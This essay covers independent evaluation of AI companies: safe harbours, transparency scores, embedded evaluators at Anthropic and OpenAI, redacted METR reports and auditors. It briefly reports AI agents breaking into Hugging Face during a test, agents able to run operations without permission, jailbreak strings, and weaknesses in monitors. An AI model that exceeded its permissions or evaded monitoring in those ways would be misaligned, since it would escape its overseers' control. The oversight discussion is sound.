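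Researchers may also worry about lawsuits. American law penalises accessing computers without authorisation and breaking digital locks on copyrighted material, but it is unclear how far either rule covers someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI's trustworthiness, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which it cannot change.

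Outsiders can afford simple tests more easily than tests of agents. Suppose a model costs $20 per million tokens. Asking it 1,000 questions ten times each, with 5,000 tokens per answer, would cost $1,000. Giving an agent 300 tasks five times each, with a million tokens per attempt, would cost $30,000. Comparing five companies' models at that price would cost $150,000. Free academic accounts can help, but the company that provides them can withdraw them. If a company changes the model without notice during a long study, the team may have to pay for the whole test again.

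### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, proposes two promises that companies could make to outside researchers. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts for this work. More than 100 researchers signed a letter supporting the idea.

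One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people before they get a protected account, or that companies could explain each ban and hear appeals. Neither arrangement would protect someone who used a flaw to cause harm. University vetting would also stop the company being tested from deciding who could test it, but it would exclude journalists and artists like Southen unless someone else vouched for them.

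A year later Longpre and a larger group considered what should happen after someone finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on all kinds of harm, and a central body to pass each report to every company it may concern. Without that body, a researcher who found one of the strings of odd characters in one company's model would have to guess which other companies' models had the same weakness and contact those companies one by one.

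Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. These schemes concentrate on dangerous instructions, such as how to make a biological weapon. OpenAI made participants in its 2025 biology scheme sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such schemes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

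Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. They also promise not to delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days except in exceptional cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. These promises cover evaluators who have been through the company's own selection process, so they may not protect a doctoral student with an ordinary account. There still seems to be no central body that takes flaw reports for the whole industry.

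### How much companies disclose

Researchers would need less special access if companies published more. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scores companies each year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, giving each up to 100 points for disclosing information about its main model, including its training data, risks and effects on the economy.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

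Some of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. The team revised its criteria for 2025 and added four companies, xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all of which scored in the bottom half. If Alibaba and DeepSeek scored about 30 each, the nine existing companies averaged 48, and the newcomers explain somewhat less than half of the drop. The new criteria may explain some of the rest. The change in the companies' order is harder to explain this way. Among the six companies that the team has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

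The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing an unsafe model in detail. Stanford HAI notes that companies that let people download their models score higher on average, but that three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, disclose little. IBM discloses the most but doesn't build one of the leading models.

### Evaluators move inside the companies

For years, academics did many of the best-known outside checks on AI companies, using whatever access they could get. In 2026, attention shifted to embedded evaluators, specialists who work inside a company under an agreement with it.

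The shift sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. On 18 September Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

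Anthropic is paying Accenture, but said it would be better for the money to come from governments or from a pool that several companies pay into (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving similar access to a team from METR, the nonprofit Tom Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the firms they assess. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

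| | Anthropic's terms for METR (October) | OpenAI's terms for four assessors (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | METR, using its own methods | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a subject; the assessor has some freedom within it |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its November report, but used Anthropic's models free | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
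| Who may redact? | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who may delay publication? | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

The October terms give METR more freedom. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a category it may remove, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so the categories protect METR only as far as Anthropic interprets them narrowly.

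OpenAI's terms differ between outside evaluators. METR can set its own priorities for one assessment, but only within a single large training run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

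Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the strangest restriction. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. One of the main reasons to embed evaluators is to find problems that arise before release, and under this rule the public may never hear about those problems. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone above the company's managers will see them.

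### Employee-like access without the employees

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

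Talking to staff is useful because an evaluator can only ask for a document they know exists. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week in March, and the evaluator would then know which logs to request. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on an approved list makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This might well discourage an employee with bad news from getting in touch.

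Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has a reasonable basis, since an employee may be mistaken or passing on gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

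### The argument over who controls the reports

If Reuters is right, Anthropic and OpenAI sought more control over what evaluators could publish than they ended up with. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the 13 October Reuters report, which relied on two people who knew about the talks. They said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, although one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by the 8th.

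The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to bar anyone from evaluating two companies at once. This would protect secrets, but an evaluator who can work for only one company has more to lose by upsetting it, and can't tell whether a problem is worse there than at other companies.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't apply to all its work, because evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. This is odd, because new evaluators are the most likely to need protection from the company. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

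### What METR could and couldn't show

On 5 November METR published an early result of this deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

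Outsiders could not have properly worked out the findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered set categories. It said the cuts were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

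A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give them the unredacted report. He accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

That is better than having to take Anthropic's word for it, because METR has less reason to mislead anyone, but readers still have to take METR's word. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that relying on an evaluator's word is particularly unsafe in a young field. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, an evaluator's private opinion of it does little to settle the question.

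METR's own staff can't always check each other's work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive work on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which company they are dealing with, and they use code names. These rules make companies more willing to share secrets, but they leave fewer people able to spot a mistake.

### Is an invited evaluator independent?

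Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started running small operations without permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

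However, any company could have dropped out without METR telling the public. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when it saw where the work was heading, which would make the published results selective. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them.

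This is close to direct evidence that METR depends on the companies. It doesn't need their money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it can't do this work without their cooperation.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties like that might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners represent a government, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

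These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, it said that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then wrote an updated review based on changes that it expected Anthropic to make. METR says its staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do this repeatedly, and a company that wanted only praise would be unlikely to keep inviting METR back. Such a company might still do so for findings that it can fix, but not for ones that threaten a launch.

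### Auditors by the end of 2026

The next outsiders to check the leading models will be auditors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The commitments are voluntary. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the auditors may have no common standard to audit against for at least a month.

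Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so paying an auditor doesn't make the audit worthless. But financial auditors need licences, follow rules that their clients didn't write, and can face lawsuits if they miss a fraud. AI auditors have few of these incentives to be strict, and one known for being difficult could lose clients to a more lenient firm.

Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. This should make it easier to compare one evaluator's freedom with another's. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. If a public body paid the evaluators and gave them a legal right to stay, companies would lose most of their control over the evaluators, but a company's own proposal may not go that far.

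### What universities can do that contracted evaluators can't

University researchers can study questions that no company has agreed to. All four of OpenAI's assessments concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring, which are important but are also the kind of safety research that Strauss and colleagues found companies already prefer. None covers bias, medical advice or jobs. An academic who wants to study whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili can start immediately with an ordinary account.

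Academics can also compare companies by name. METR tried not to invite such comparisons, whereas the Transparency Index ranks companies publicly, and the academics who produce it lose little if Meta is annoyed by its low score. Academics can also study people as well as models, over years if necessary, by following pupils whose schools adopt a chatbot and pupils whose schools don't. A six-week assessment is too short for this, however many internal documents the evaluators read.

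Universities can also publish all their evidence if they used data they are free to share. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, points out that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Academics can develop better methods on open-weight models, where anyone can repeat the test, and embedded evaluators can then use those methods on closed models.

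Outsiders can also check the evaluators. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less well tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders could investigate the difference using public benchmark scores alone.

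Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed, but it need not stay secret forever. A training method loses much of its commercial value once rivals catch up, so a company could agree to release the redacted passages after two or three years unless they would still help an attacker. Academics could then see whether the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusions, and evaluators would know from the start that others would check their work.
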